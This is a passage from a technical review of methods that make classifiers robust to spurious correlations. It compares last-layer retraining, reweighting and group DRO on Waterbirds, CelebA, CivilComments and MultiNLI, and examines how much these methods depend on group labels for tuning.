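| ERM on 95%, last layer on 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

The split gained 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments, the two datasets with the most unequal classes. It lost 3 points on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal. LaBonte and colleagues also claim a gain on Waterbirds, but this table shows none. Another of their tables lists 77.4% on Waterbirds, the best result from four splits.

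Last-layer retraining needs data the network has not trained on. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on the training data, worst-group accuracy stayed within two points of ERM on every dataset.

They also varied the number of worst-group examples in the held-out set while keeping its total size fixed. On CelebA, they started with 92 people from each group and replaced blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23, and 61.1% with two or three. On CivilComments, it fell only slightly, from 76.1% with the full number of worst-group comments to 75.3% with 2.5% of them. An ERM model without class balancing scored 63.8% on CivilComments, so nearly all the improvement came from balancing the classes.

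### Choosing held-out examples by disagreement

To close the gap to DFR, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which trains on only a small part of the held-out set. Its best version compares the finished network's predictions on the held-out examples with those of a copy saved early in ERM training. The 20, 100 or 500 examples on which the two disagree most become the new training set, and only these need class labels. SELF then finetunes the existing last layer on them, with class balancing, instead of training a new one.

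A simplified model explains why disagreement should find minority examples. Suppose each network's score is α times a core feature plus β times a spurious feature, plus terms that are the same for both networks. Suppose also that α + β is the same for both, so a network that gives the spurious feature 0.3 more weight gives the core feature 0.3 less. The difference between their scores is then

0.3 × |core − spurious|

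For example, if a waterbird's core feature is 2, the two networks' scores differ by 0.3 on water, where its spurious feature is +1, and by 0.9 on land, where it is −1. It doesn't matter which network relies more on the shortcut. Just Train Twice, by contrast, requires the early network to be the worse one, but on CivilComments worst-group accuracy falls as training continues.

The next table compares ways of choosing the examples.

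| Examples used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole held-out set, new last layer | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest loss under the ERM model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Greatest disagreement with the early network | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Choosing examples by disagreement comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset. But choosing them at random does nearly as well on three of the four, and on CelebA it achieves about two thirds of the improvement over retraining on all the examples, though with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Part of SELF's advantage may therefore come from tuning, because LaBonte and colleagues chose its learning rate and number of examples by worst-group accuracy on group-labeled data, while class-balanced retraining had fixed settings.

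The sets selected on CelebA support this reading. Blond men made up 2% of the examples with the greatest disagreement, compared with 1% of the held-out set and 25% of a group-balanced set. But on CivilComments, selecting by disagreement raised the worst group's share from 7% to 24%.

### Weighting examples by the model's confidence

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), another method from 2023, keeps the whole held-out set and changes the loss. It gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

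β_y · exp(−γ · pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the ERM model gives to the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ ≥ 0 is a setting. AFR then divides the weights by their sum. With γ = 0 the exponential is always 1 and only the class balancing remains. A larger γ puts more weight on the examples that the ERM model handles badly.

Suppose γ = 4, and the ERM model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.20 for a waterbird on land. Both birds are in the same class, so β_y cancels in the ratio of their weights. The remaining factors are exp(−4 × 0.95) = 0.022 and exp(−4 × 0.20) = 0.449, so the bird on land counts about 20 times as much. The Waterbirds training data has 19 waterbirds on water for each one on land. If every waterbird had one of these two probabilities, the 19 birds on water would have a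 combined weight of 0.425, against 0.449 for the one on land. The weights would then balance the two groups almost exactly, even though AFR computes them without group labels.

Real probabilities vary within each group, so the balance is never this exact. Mislabeled images are also a risk, because if the ERM model gave such an image's recorded class a probability of 0.01, the image would count 43 times as much as the waterbird on water.

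### Two explanations that failed

LaBonte and Muthukumar returned to the free lunch in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025). They and their coauthors first suspected that it came from a difference between data the network has seen and data it has not. They based this hypothesis on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink toward the class average late in training.

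If training features collapse to their class average, which comes mostly from majority examples, a last layer fitted to them would be biased toward the shortcut. Held-out features do not collapse in the same way, and a last layer refitted on them should also approach the maximum-margin classifier, which has good worst-group accuracy under some conditions. Refitting on held-out data might therefore remove the bias even if the groups were unbalanced.

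Hill and colleagues measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages. Their measure reaches zero at full collapse. Computing it exactly for their ResNet50 would have required 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes. Although they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps on all four datasets, the measure never approached zero. It stayed roughly constant after the first few epochs, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

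The evidence did not support the margin half of the hypothesis either. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution, so reaching that solution cannot explain its accuracy. A group's smallest margin was also only weakly correlated with its test accuracy on Waterbirds (0.27 to 0.29) and CivilComments (−0.14 to 0.06). Hill and colleagues describe the two as uncorrelated, which is too strong for CelebA, where the correlations were about 0.5.

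### Retraining helps when the held-out set is better balanced

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples in each class. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the ERM training data and, separately, in the held-out set, keeping the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage fixed. At a held-out ratio of 1.0, the method is DFR. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out data. On Waterbirds, for example, they compared ERM on all the data with ERM on 80% followed by retraining on the other 20%.

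Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training data. When its ratio was lower, retraining did worse. Refitting the last layer at a given ratio also gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a network with ERM at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments.

The correlation between the worst-group accuracies of ERM and retraining was at least 0.995 on CivilComments and between 0.90 and 0.96 on Waterbirds. It was weaker on MultiNLI (0.74 to 0.87) and erratic on CelebA, where it was 0.35 at one held-out ratio and 0.93 at another. Two accuracies can be highly correlated without being equal, so the direct comparison at matched ratios is the better evidence.

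With the four datasets in their usual proportions and no class balancing in either stage, retraining was again either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it.

Better group balance in the retraining data accounts for most of the earlier gains. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which is far better balanced than the training data. When they used a split of the training data instead, the gain disappeared.

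On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline used class upsampling. In the 2024 comparison of class-balancing methods, worst-group accuracy under class upsampling collapsed during long training on both datasets. Retraining only a linear layer on fixed features avoids that collapse. Hill and colleagues took a CelebA network that had done badly under class upweighting, refit its last layer with class balancing, and matched the best class-balanced ERM model to within one standard deviation. So the gain from last-layer retraining on these datasets was mostly accuracy that ERM would have reached with a better choice of class balancing.

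The same explanation applies to AFR, because its loss weights approximate group weights. The held-out set may have the same mix of groups as the training data, but the weights give minority groups more influence on the loss, as a better-balanced set would.

### What survives of the free lunch

Three of the combinations Hill and colleagues tried beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments. But they tried 64 combinations (four balancing options in each of two stages, on four datasets) and ran each three times, so a few such results could be luck.

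The practical case for retraining is stronger, because a developer can take a network that someone else trained without any balancing and correct it with a small held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues found that class-balanced retraining gave worst-group accuracies within 2.6 points of each other whether or not the first stage had balanced the classes. Using group labels for the held-out set still helps where they exist. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, DFR consistently beat class-balanced ERM, although on CelebA it worked better when they discarded examples than when they upsampled or upweighted the small groups.

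Group balance does not explain everything, though. On CivilComments, the worst group made up 51% of the examples SELF selected by highest loss and only 24% of those it selected by disagreement, but selecting by disagreement scored 16 points higher. The last layer could fit just 0.4% of the high-loss examples. Many were probably mislabeled or too hard for the existing features, so having more worst-group examples among them helped little. Hill and colleagues call group balance the primary cause but accept that the particular examples chosen may also matter.

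### Getting more from the held-out set

If better balance matters, a developer with some group labels should use them on data that the network has not seen. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) developed such a method at the same time as DFR, in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. They train the network with ERM on one part of the data, without group labels, and then run group DRO on only the last layer, using a separate part with group labels.

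On Waterbirds, the second stage used 30% of the training data. Ordinary group DRO's validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs while its training accuracy stayed near 100%. Restricting group DRO to one linear layer limits how much it can memorize. A larger share for the second stage gives the last layer more minority examples but leaves fewer images for learning features. The 30% share contains only about 17 waterbirds on land.

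Another option is to make better use of the examples through their weights. The zero-loss and margin arguments showed why loss weights fade in a network that can fit every training example. A last layer often cannot separate its retraining data, so weights continue to matter there, but Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, argue that the usual ones are too small. They consider two classes, with the smaller one making up a share π of the data, and a retraining set whose number of features d is below its number of examples n but of similar size. For squared loss and bell-shaped features with equal spread in every direction, the weight on the smaller class that gives both classes the same error is

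(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ), with δ = d/n

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, and the second is a correction that disappears when examples are plentiful. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4 and the corrected weight is 7. If δ reaches 2π, no finite weight can equalize the errors.

In the same example, with the class centers two standard deviations either side of the midpoint, the formulas give a worst-class error of 5.5% with the corrected weight and 9.1% when the larger class is cut down to the size of the smaller. Solving the same equations for the usual weight of 4 gives 5.6%, so the correction barely improves on the usual weight here, although Stromberg and colleagues describe its advantage as strong.

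Stromberg and colleagues' experiments with real images suggest that the formula matters mainly for very small retraining sets. Because a network's 2,048 features (512 in a smaller one) would usually outnumber the examples, they count only the directions that carry 99% of the variance, which gave three for CelebA. For a hair-texture task with 21% of examples in the smaller class, the formula raises the weight from 3.8 to 5.3 with 20 retraining images and leaves it at 3.8 with 1,000. The theory covers only class weights. They say their framework extends to groups, but they have not worked out that case.

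*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* gives every held-out example its own weight. The method, GSR, holds out about 10% of the training data without group labels and splits the group-labeled validation data in two, one half to guide the weights and the other to choose the model. It fits the last layer on the weighted held-out examples, then asks how the loss on the guiding half would change if example i counted slightly more. For a last layer with an ℓ₂ penalty, the answer has an exact formula, called an influence function:

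influence of example i = −G · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, G is the gradient of the loss on the guiding data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative influence means raising the weight of example i would lower the loss on the guiding data.

With a single parameter, if G is 0.5 and gᵢ is 0.2, the influence is −1 when H is 0.1 and −0.01 when H is 10. High curvature means that the other examples already constrain the parameter strongly, so giving one example more weight barely changes it. GSR computes influences for each group and, like group DRO, gives more emphasis to groups with high loss. It then adjusts the example weights and repeats.

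The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the DFR figures from the original experiments.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| GSR without H | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| GSR | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |

GSR uses as many group labels as DFR and improves on it by one point on average, with most of the gain on MultiNLI. Its best models did not give every group the same total weight, and weights varied widely within groups. Equal group sizes are therefore a good default for retraining the last layer, but they are not always optimal.

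### When the group labels are wrong

Even a low error rate in group labels can undo much of the balancing, because a small fraction of a large group can add many mislabeled examples to a small one. Suppose a held-out set has 10,000 waterbirds, 9,500 on water and 500 on land, and 5% of the background labels are wrong at random. The group labeled "land" then contains 475 birds on land and 475 on water. After a developer balances the two labeled groups, only about 25% of the waterbirds are on land, instead of 50%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the share falls to about 16%.

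The damage from wrong labels depends on how imbalanced the groups are. If the two groups are equally large, as in the Waterbirds validation set, random errors leave the balance unchanged. Alloula and colleagues saw group DRO's performance begin to drop only when more than 10% of labels were wrong, but in their data the shortcut failed for one example in eight, compared with one in twenty here.

Class balancing, SELF and AFR do not fit the last layer to group labels, so errors in those labels cannot affect that step. GSR does not need group labels for the held-out examples either. One of the Waterbirds images it weighted most heavily shows a waterbird against a mix of land and water, which makes the recorded label doubtful. GSR still depends on correct labels in the data that guide the weights. A 2024 paper by Stromberg, Ayyagari and others on noisy group labels in last-layer retraining recommends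 ignoring group annotations altogether. By the arithmetic above, that advice makes most sense when the held-out set is as skewed as the training data and the labels are unreliable.

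## How much do the methods depend on group labels for tuning?

Methods such as Just Train Twice (JTT) don't use group labels for training, but in most published results researchers still used validation group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Several experiments measured how much accuracy the methods lose without those validation labels.

### Tuning for average accuracy

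Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice on the validation data, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
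| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three methods had lower worst-group accuracy than an ERM model tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. JTT's scores were close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ERM models trained to fit all the data. One likely reason is that tuning for average accuracy can select settings that turn JTT into ERM, which happens when JTT repeats the error set only once or trains the first model so long that it makes no mistakes.

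Idrissi and colleagues ran the same kind of test on seven methods and four datasets. The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets. The third column is the second column minus the loss they report.

| Method | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
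| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. ERM tuned with group labels (73.5%) beats every method tuned without them, including the three that train on group labels. The comparison is a little artificial, because a developer with group labels for the training data could hold some of that data out for tuning. Training on group labels still helps, since group DRO beats ERM by 7 points when both are tuned with group labels.

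Researchers still use group labels for tuning. Park and colleagues chose the final checkpoint of every method in their 2025 comparison by worst-group accuracy, including the methods that train without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well those methods would work without any group labels. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) reports that true validation group labels raised the worst-group accuracy of every group-inferring method tested.

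### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker ℓ₂ penalty and more training epochs. Both make it easier for a network to memorize the minority examples.

In the 2019 group DRO experiments on CelebA, the stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 46 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, so a developer who compared only average accuracy would have rejected it.

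Some methods depend on the stopping point more than others. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned for the worst group on Waterbirds, the best group upsampling run stopped after 3 of 360 epochs and the best group DRO run after 6, while the best group subsampling run lasted about 175. Group subsampling keeps its worst-group accuracy through long training, which probably explains why it lost the least in the table above. But class subsampling is also fairly stable during training and lost the most, so stability can't fully explain the differences.

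The harm from tuning by average accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the validation set. The Waterbirds validation images are balanced by background, and about 12% of them show waterbirds on land, so average accuracy is a reasonable guide. POTER, the method from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), reached 89.3% on Waterbirds when tuned by average validation accuracy with no group labels at any stage, and 90.9% with group labels. The paper says this tuning requires validation data that resemble the test data.

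JTT's 24-point loss on the same dataset seems too large for a plain average. Liu and colleagues may have weighted the groups by their training shares, as Sagawa and colleagues did when reporting averages. A weighted average would be closer to what most developers face, since a validation set split at random from the training data has the same skew.

### How many labels does tuning need?

To see how much tuning depends on the number of group labels, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the validation set.

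| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The caption of their table says the drop at one twentieth is on CelebA, but the numbers show it on Waterbirds. The three identical scores on CelebA suggest that the search picked the same settings each time.

The number of examples from the worst group matters more than the size of the set. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the validation set has n examples from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

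√(p(1 − p)/n)

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, about 135 of the images show waterbirds on land. For a model with 90% accuracy on this group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.6 points. With a tenth of the set, the group has about 13 images and the standard error rises to about 8 points. With a twentieth, it has six or seven images, so a single image changes the measured accuracy by about 15 points.

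CelebA's validation set is almost 17 times as large as Waterbirds', but if its groups have the same shares as in training, it includes only about 170 blond men, so its worst-group accuracy is about as noisy. A Waterbirds validation set with the training proportions would have about 14 waterbirds on land, about as many as the balanced set has after nine tenths of its images are removed.

This noise matters most when the candidate models have similar worst-group accuracy. Suppose a developer compares a model that is right on 90% of the worst group with one that is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. With 135 examples, the worse model looks better about 11% of the time, and with 13 examples about 35% of the time. If the worse model is right on only 60%, it looks better about 3% of the time even with 13 examples. A dozen examples are therefore enough to reject a model that relies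 on the shortcut, but not to choose reliably between two good models. This fits JTT's results at one tenth of the Waterbirds set, where the bad settings performed very poorly.

Small samples are more misleading when the search covers many candidates. If 50 candidates all had a true worst-group accuracy of 80%, each would have a 5.5% chance of getting 13 out of 13 images right, so on average two or three would appear perfect. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the best candidate's validation score will still usually be higher than its true accuracy.

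*ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, draws a different lesson from simulations. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning for worst-group loss improved worst-group loss. With 260, the worst-group measure was so noisy that tuning by total loss was often more reliable. Average accuracy is less noisy than worst-group accuracy but can be a biased guide to worst-group performance. On the shortcut benchmarks, this bias is a larger problem than noise. Tuning by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by about 16 points for the methods in Idrissi's comparison, roughly twice the standard error of an accuracy measured on 13 examples. Tuning by total loss when data is scarce makes more sense where the average and the worst group favor similar models.

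More labels do not help if they are wrong. POTER, which reweights the training data using a small reference set, reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with only about 60 examples in that set. With 30% of the reference set's class labels wrong, it reached 82.5%. On the Follicles image dataset, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found only a fragile link between validation and test scores, even with true labels for the spurious attribute. With labels inferred by an algorithm, choosing a model by its validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

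Group labels also can't help with groups that are absent from the validation set. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, using photographs of a robotic arm holding colored objects. The task was to name the object's shape, and each shape appeared in only some of the colors in both the training and validation data. With two colors per shape, the training data covered a third of the combinations in the test set. ERM and JTT both scored 31.9% and group DRO scored 31.2%, so none of them generalized to combinations it hadn't seen.

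### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues tested how well 20 algorithms work when a developer has class labels but no group labels. Their 12 datasets cover photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They ran each algorithm with group labels for both training and validation data, for validation data only, and for neither. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random hyperparameter combinations and reran the best one with three random seeds, training more than 10,000 models in total.

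When they had validation group labels, they selected models by worst-group accuracy. When they did not, they used worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Selecting models without validation group labels lowered worst-group test accuracy by less than two points on average.

In a separate test, they examined only when to stop training. They compared each stopping criterion with an oracle that stopped at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. The table shows how many points each criterion lost relative to the oracle. Balanced accuracy is the average of the class accuracies.

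| Criterion | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Overall AUC | 2.6 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 criteria, or tied for best, on 10 of the 12 datasets. But on CelebA its loss had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across models, so a single model could lose 10 points or more.

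The CelebA results also help explain why worst-class accuracy works as a criterion. When groups are weighted by their training-set sizes, the ERM model of Liu and colleagues correctly classifies 86.7% of blond people and 97.1% of everyone else. The worst class is therefore the blond one, which includes the worst group, blond men. They make up about 6% of that class but 0.9% of all images, so worst-class accuracy gives them almost seven times as much weight as average accuracy does. Worst-class accuracy still depends mostly on blond women. It probably helps blond men mainly because a model that predicts "blond" more readily classifies more of both groups correctly.

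Selecting models by worst-class accuracy can fail when the classes are balanced and the validation data contain the shortcut. Suppose two classes are the same size and the shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of each. A model that uses only the shortcut has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. It would be selected over a model that is right on 90% of every group. Yang and colleagues' results are encouraging partly because the worst group in many of these datasets belongs to a rare class.

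Without group labels, some algorithms beat ERM and others did worse. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 60.1% for JTT, 57.8% for CVaR DRO and 52.9% for Learning from Failure. On CelebA, JTT reached 48.3% and ERM 57.6%. Even with a better selection criterion, JTT, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure did not regain the advantage they had in the original experiments. DFR did best, with 66.2%, balancing classes because it had no group labels. Classifier re-training, which also refits the last layer with class-balanced sampling, reached 66.1%, and group DRO with classes in place of groups reached 64.5%.

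Yang and colleagues explain this pattern by the type of imbalance in each dataset. They separately balanced the data used to learn features and the data used to fit the classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance, while balancing the feature-learning data changed it little. On datasets where some attribute values were merely rare, balancing the feature-learning data raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and balancing the classifier's data did not help. Neither helped when the test set had attribute values missing from training.

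They acknowledge that they considered only one spurious attribute at a time and ignored wrong labels. Even so, worst-class accuracy takes little effort to compute and adopt. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) compared it with average and worst-group accuracy as selection criteria and used it when group labels were unavailable.

### Validating on inferred groups

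Another option is to infer groups in the validation data and tune for accuracy on the worst one. GEORGE does this, and its paper, *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), calls worst-cluster accuracy an acceptable proxy for choosing a model. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorts the validation images into the clusters found in the training images. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) assigns each validation example to the inferred training group whose average model output is closest.

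Tsirigotis and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to find the groups. They train a network on images without class labels (self-supervised learning), then fit a linear classifier on its frozen features. Because the classifier has so little capacity, it tends to rely on the shortcut. They split the validation set by the true class and the classifier's prediction, which gives K² cells for K classes. On Waterbirds, the cell of waterbirds misclassified as landbirds should contain mostly waterbirds on land. They tune for the average accuracy over the cells or, for tasks with few classes, the lowest cell accuracy.

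They use the same simple classifier to correct the training loss. For each image, they add to the network's score for class y the term

η · log P(y | ŷ)

where ŷ is the simple classifier's prediction, P comes from the training data, and η sets the strength of the correction. They remove the term at test time. Suppose that η is 1 and 90% of the images that the simple classifier calls waterbirds really are waterbirds. The waterbird score then gets −0.11 and the landbird score −2.30. To get a landbird on water right during training, the network has to find strong evidence in the bird itself.

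Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the criterion with a hyperparameter search on corrupted photographs, where the type of corruption matched the class in 99% of the training images. The validation score's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised features and 0.69 when they trained the simple model on class labels from the start. They attribute the difference to overfitting, because a network that fits the whole training set no longer separates the images by the shortcut, and the criterion then reduces to ordinary validation accuracy. The confidence intervals of the two correlations overlap slightly, so the evidence for this explanation is moderate.

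The full method, uLA, reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels in training or tuning. For comparison, the paper lists an ERM model tuned with validation group labels, which reached 86.7% and 77.8%. So uLA is clearly better only on CelebA, where its standard deviation was 3.7 points. The paper's table also lists an ERM model at 72.6% and 47.2% as using no group labels, but these scores match those of Liu and colleagues' ERM, which was tuned with group labels.

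*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) provides a cleaner test, because it compares the same method tuned with and without group labels. The method, EVaLS, splits the validation set in half. It retrains the last layer on the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples of each class in one half. These examples are better balanced than the original data, because minority examples tend to have high losses. It uses the other half to choose k. EIIL splits that half into two environments, which are then split by class, and EVaLS picks the k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst of the resulting parts.

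EVaLS reached 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. EVaLS-GL, a version tuned with true group labels, reached 89.4% and 84.6%. The differences are within the variation between runs. Waterbirds is again an easy case because both halves of its validation set have balanced backgrounds, but CelebA's validation set has no comparable balance.

Inferred groups work only when the split separates minority from majority examples. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments of a class. In the toxic class of CivilComments it differed by 0.8 points, and in two of the three classes of MultiNLI by 1.1 and 1.9. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat both text datasets as out of scope for EVaLS.

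These criteria also rely on the assumption used to infer training groups, that the feature a simple model prefers is the misleading one. In the plant example, berry color may be either a shortcut or the core feature, and a validation score based on a model's mistakes would reject the right classifier in one of those two cases. Ghaznavi and colleagues accept this limit. They aim to reduce a trained model's reliance on whatever it learned most strongly, and do not claim to identify which features are spurious.

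*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) introduces CFKD, which uses outside knowledge instead. CFKD edits validation images to produce counterfactuals, which change the model's answer, and asks a teacher whether each edit is legitimate. If the model relies on the background, changing only the background may change its answer, and the teacher should reject that edit. The selection score is the share of edits that the teacher accepts. This removes the need for group labels, but the teacher, whether human or automated, still has to know what the core feature is.

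### Should group labels tune the model or train it?

In arguing for DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues said that anyone with validation group labels should use them to fit the model. A comparison by Ghaznavi and colleagues, which takes many scores from earlier papers, allows a rough check of this claim. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
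|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| SELF | Tuning | 91.6 | 83.9 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| JTT | Tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| EVaLS-GL | Tuning | 89.4 | 84.6 | 68.0 | 75.1 |

DFR scores best on three of the four datasets, but its lead is large only on CelebA, where it beats the next best method by 3.7 points. Fitting to the group labels therefore helps, but by much less than the 10 to 24 points Idrissi's methods lost without group labels for tuning.

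The case for fitting a model to the group labels, instead of using them only for tuning, is stronger when labels are scarce. With about 60 labeled Waterbirds images, Ghosal and Li's PG-DRO, which fits a background predictor to the labels, beat JTT by 13 points. JTT uses the labels only to compare whole training runs, and with so few labels that comparison depends on six or seven images of waterbirds on land.

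Training on group labels can also make a method easier to tune. Idrissi and colleagues compared the five best settings for each method. For methods that train on group labels, the best and fifth-best settings differed by at most 2.7 points, but for class upsampling on CivilComments, the top five ranged from 68.3% to 52.6%. DFR has only one setting to choose, and each candidate requires training a new linear classifier instead of two new networks.

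A developer can also split the group-labeled validation data, as Nguyen and colleagues do, by fitting the last layer on one half and selecting the model on the other. On Waterbirds, this leaves about 67 waterbirds on land for selection, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3.7 points. That is acceptable if there are few candidates to compare.

The advice assumes that the labels record the attribute that causes the failure. If they record a different one, fitting to them can do harm, as Alloula and colleagues found, and worst-group accuracy computed from them would be misleading for tuning. Even a developer with the right labels needs to keep some out of both fitting and tuning to get an unbiased measure of the finished model's worst-group accuracy. Label-free methods also need group labels for this measurement. POTER's label-free version used none to build or choose the model, but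 its worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds could be measured only because the test images had group labels.

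## How large are the gains, and do they hold beyond the standard benchmarks?

A method's gain is usually its worst-group accuracy minus that of an ERM model, so it depends on how good the ERM model is. Five papers that tested ERM on Waterbirds reported worst-group accuracies from 63.7% to 85.5%. The table shows each paper's worst-group accuracy in percent for ERM and then group DRO, with the gain in brackets. The only paper not mentioned earlier, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), tests eight methods on five image datasets.

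| Paper | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7 → 91.4 (27.7) | 47.8 → 88.9 (41.1) | 66.4 → 77.7 (11.3) |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 → 91.4 (18.8) | 47.2 → 88.9 (41.7) | 67.9 → 77.7 (9.8) |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 → 91.4 (16.5) | 46.9 → 88.9 (42.0) | 65.9 → 77.7 (11.8) |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1 → 85.7 (5.6) | 78.7 → 89.4 (10.7) | not tested |
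| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5 → 87.1 (1.6) | 79.7 → 86.9 (7.2) | 67.6 → 78.0 (10.4) |

The group DRO scores in the first three rows are identical to the decimal, so Liu and Kirichenko probably compared their own ERM models with Sagawa and colleagues' published figures. If so, only the first row and the last two are independent measurements of group DRO.

Group DRO's score varies much less than the ERM baseline's. From the first row to the last, Group DRO's gain shrinks by 26 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA, mostly because the ERM models are better.

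On MultiNLI, every ERM model had a worst-group accuracy between 65.9% and 67.9%, however extensively researchers tuned it. Group DRO's gain of 10 to 12 points there is the best-replicated large gain in the table.

### What changed in the tuning

Both Sagawa's and Idrissi's teams chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so using group labels for tuning does not explain the difference. For the results in the table, Sagawa's team searched over the ℓ₂ penalty strength and the stopping point, while Idrissi's team also varied the learning rate and batch size.

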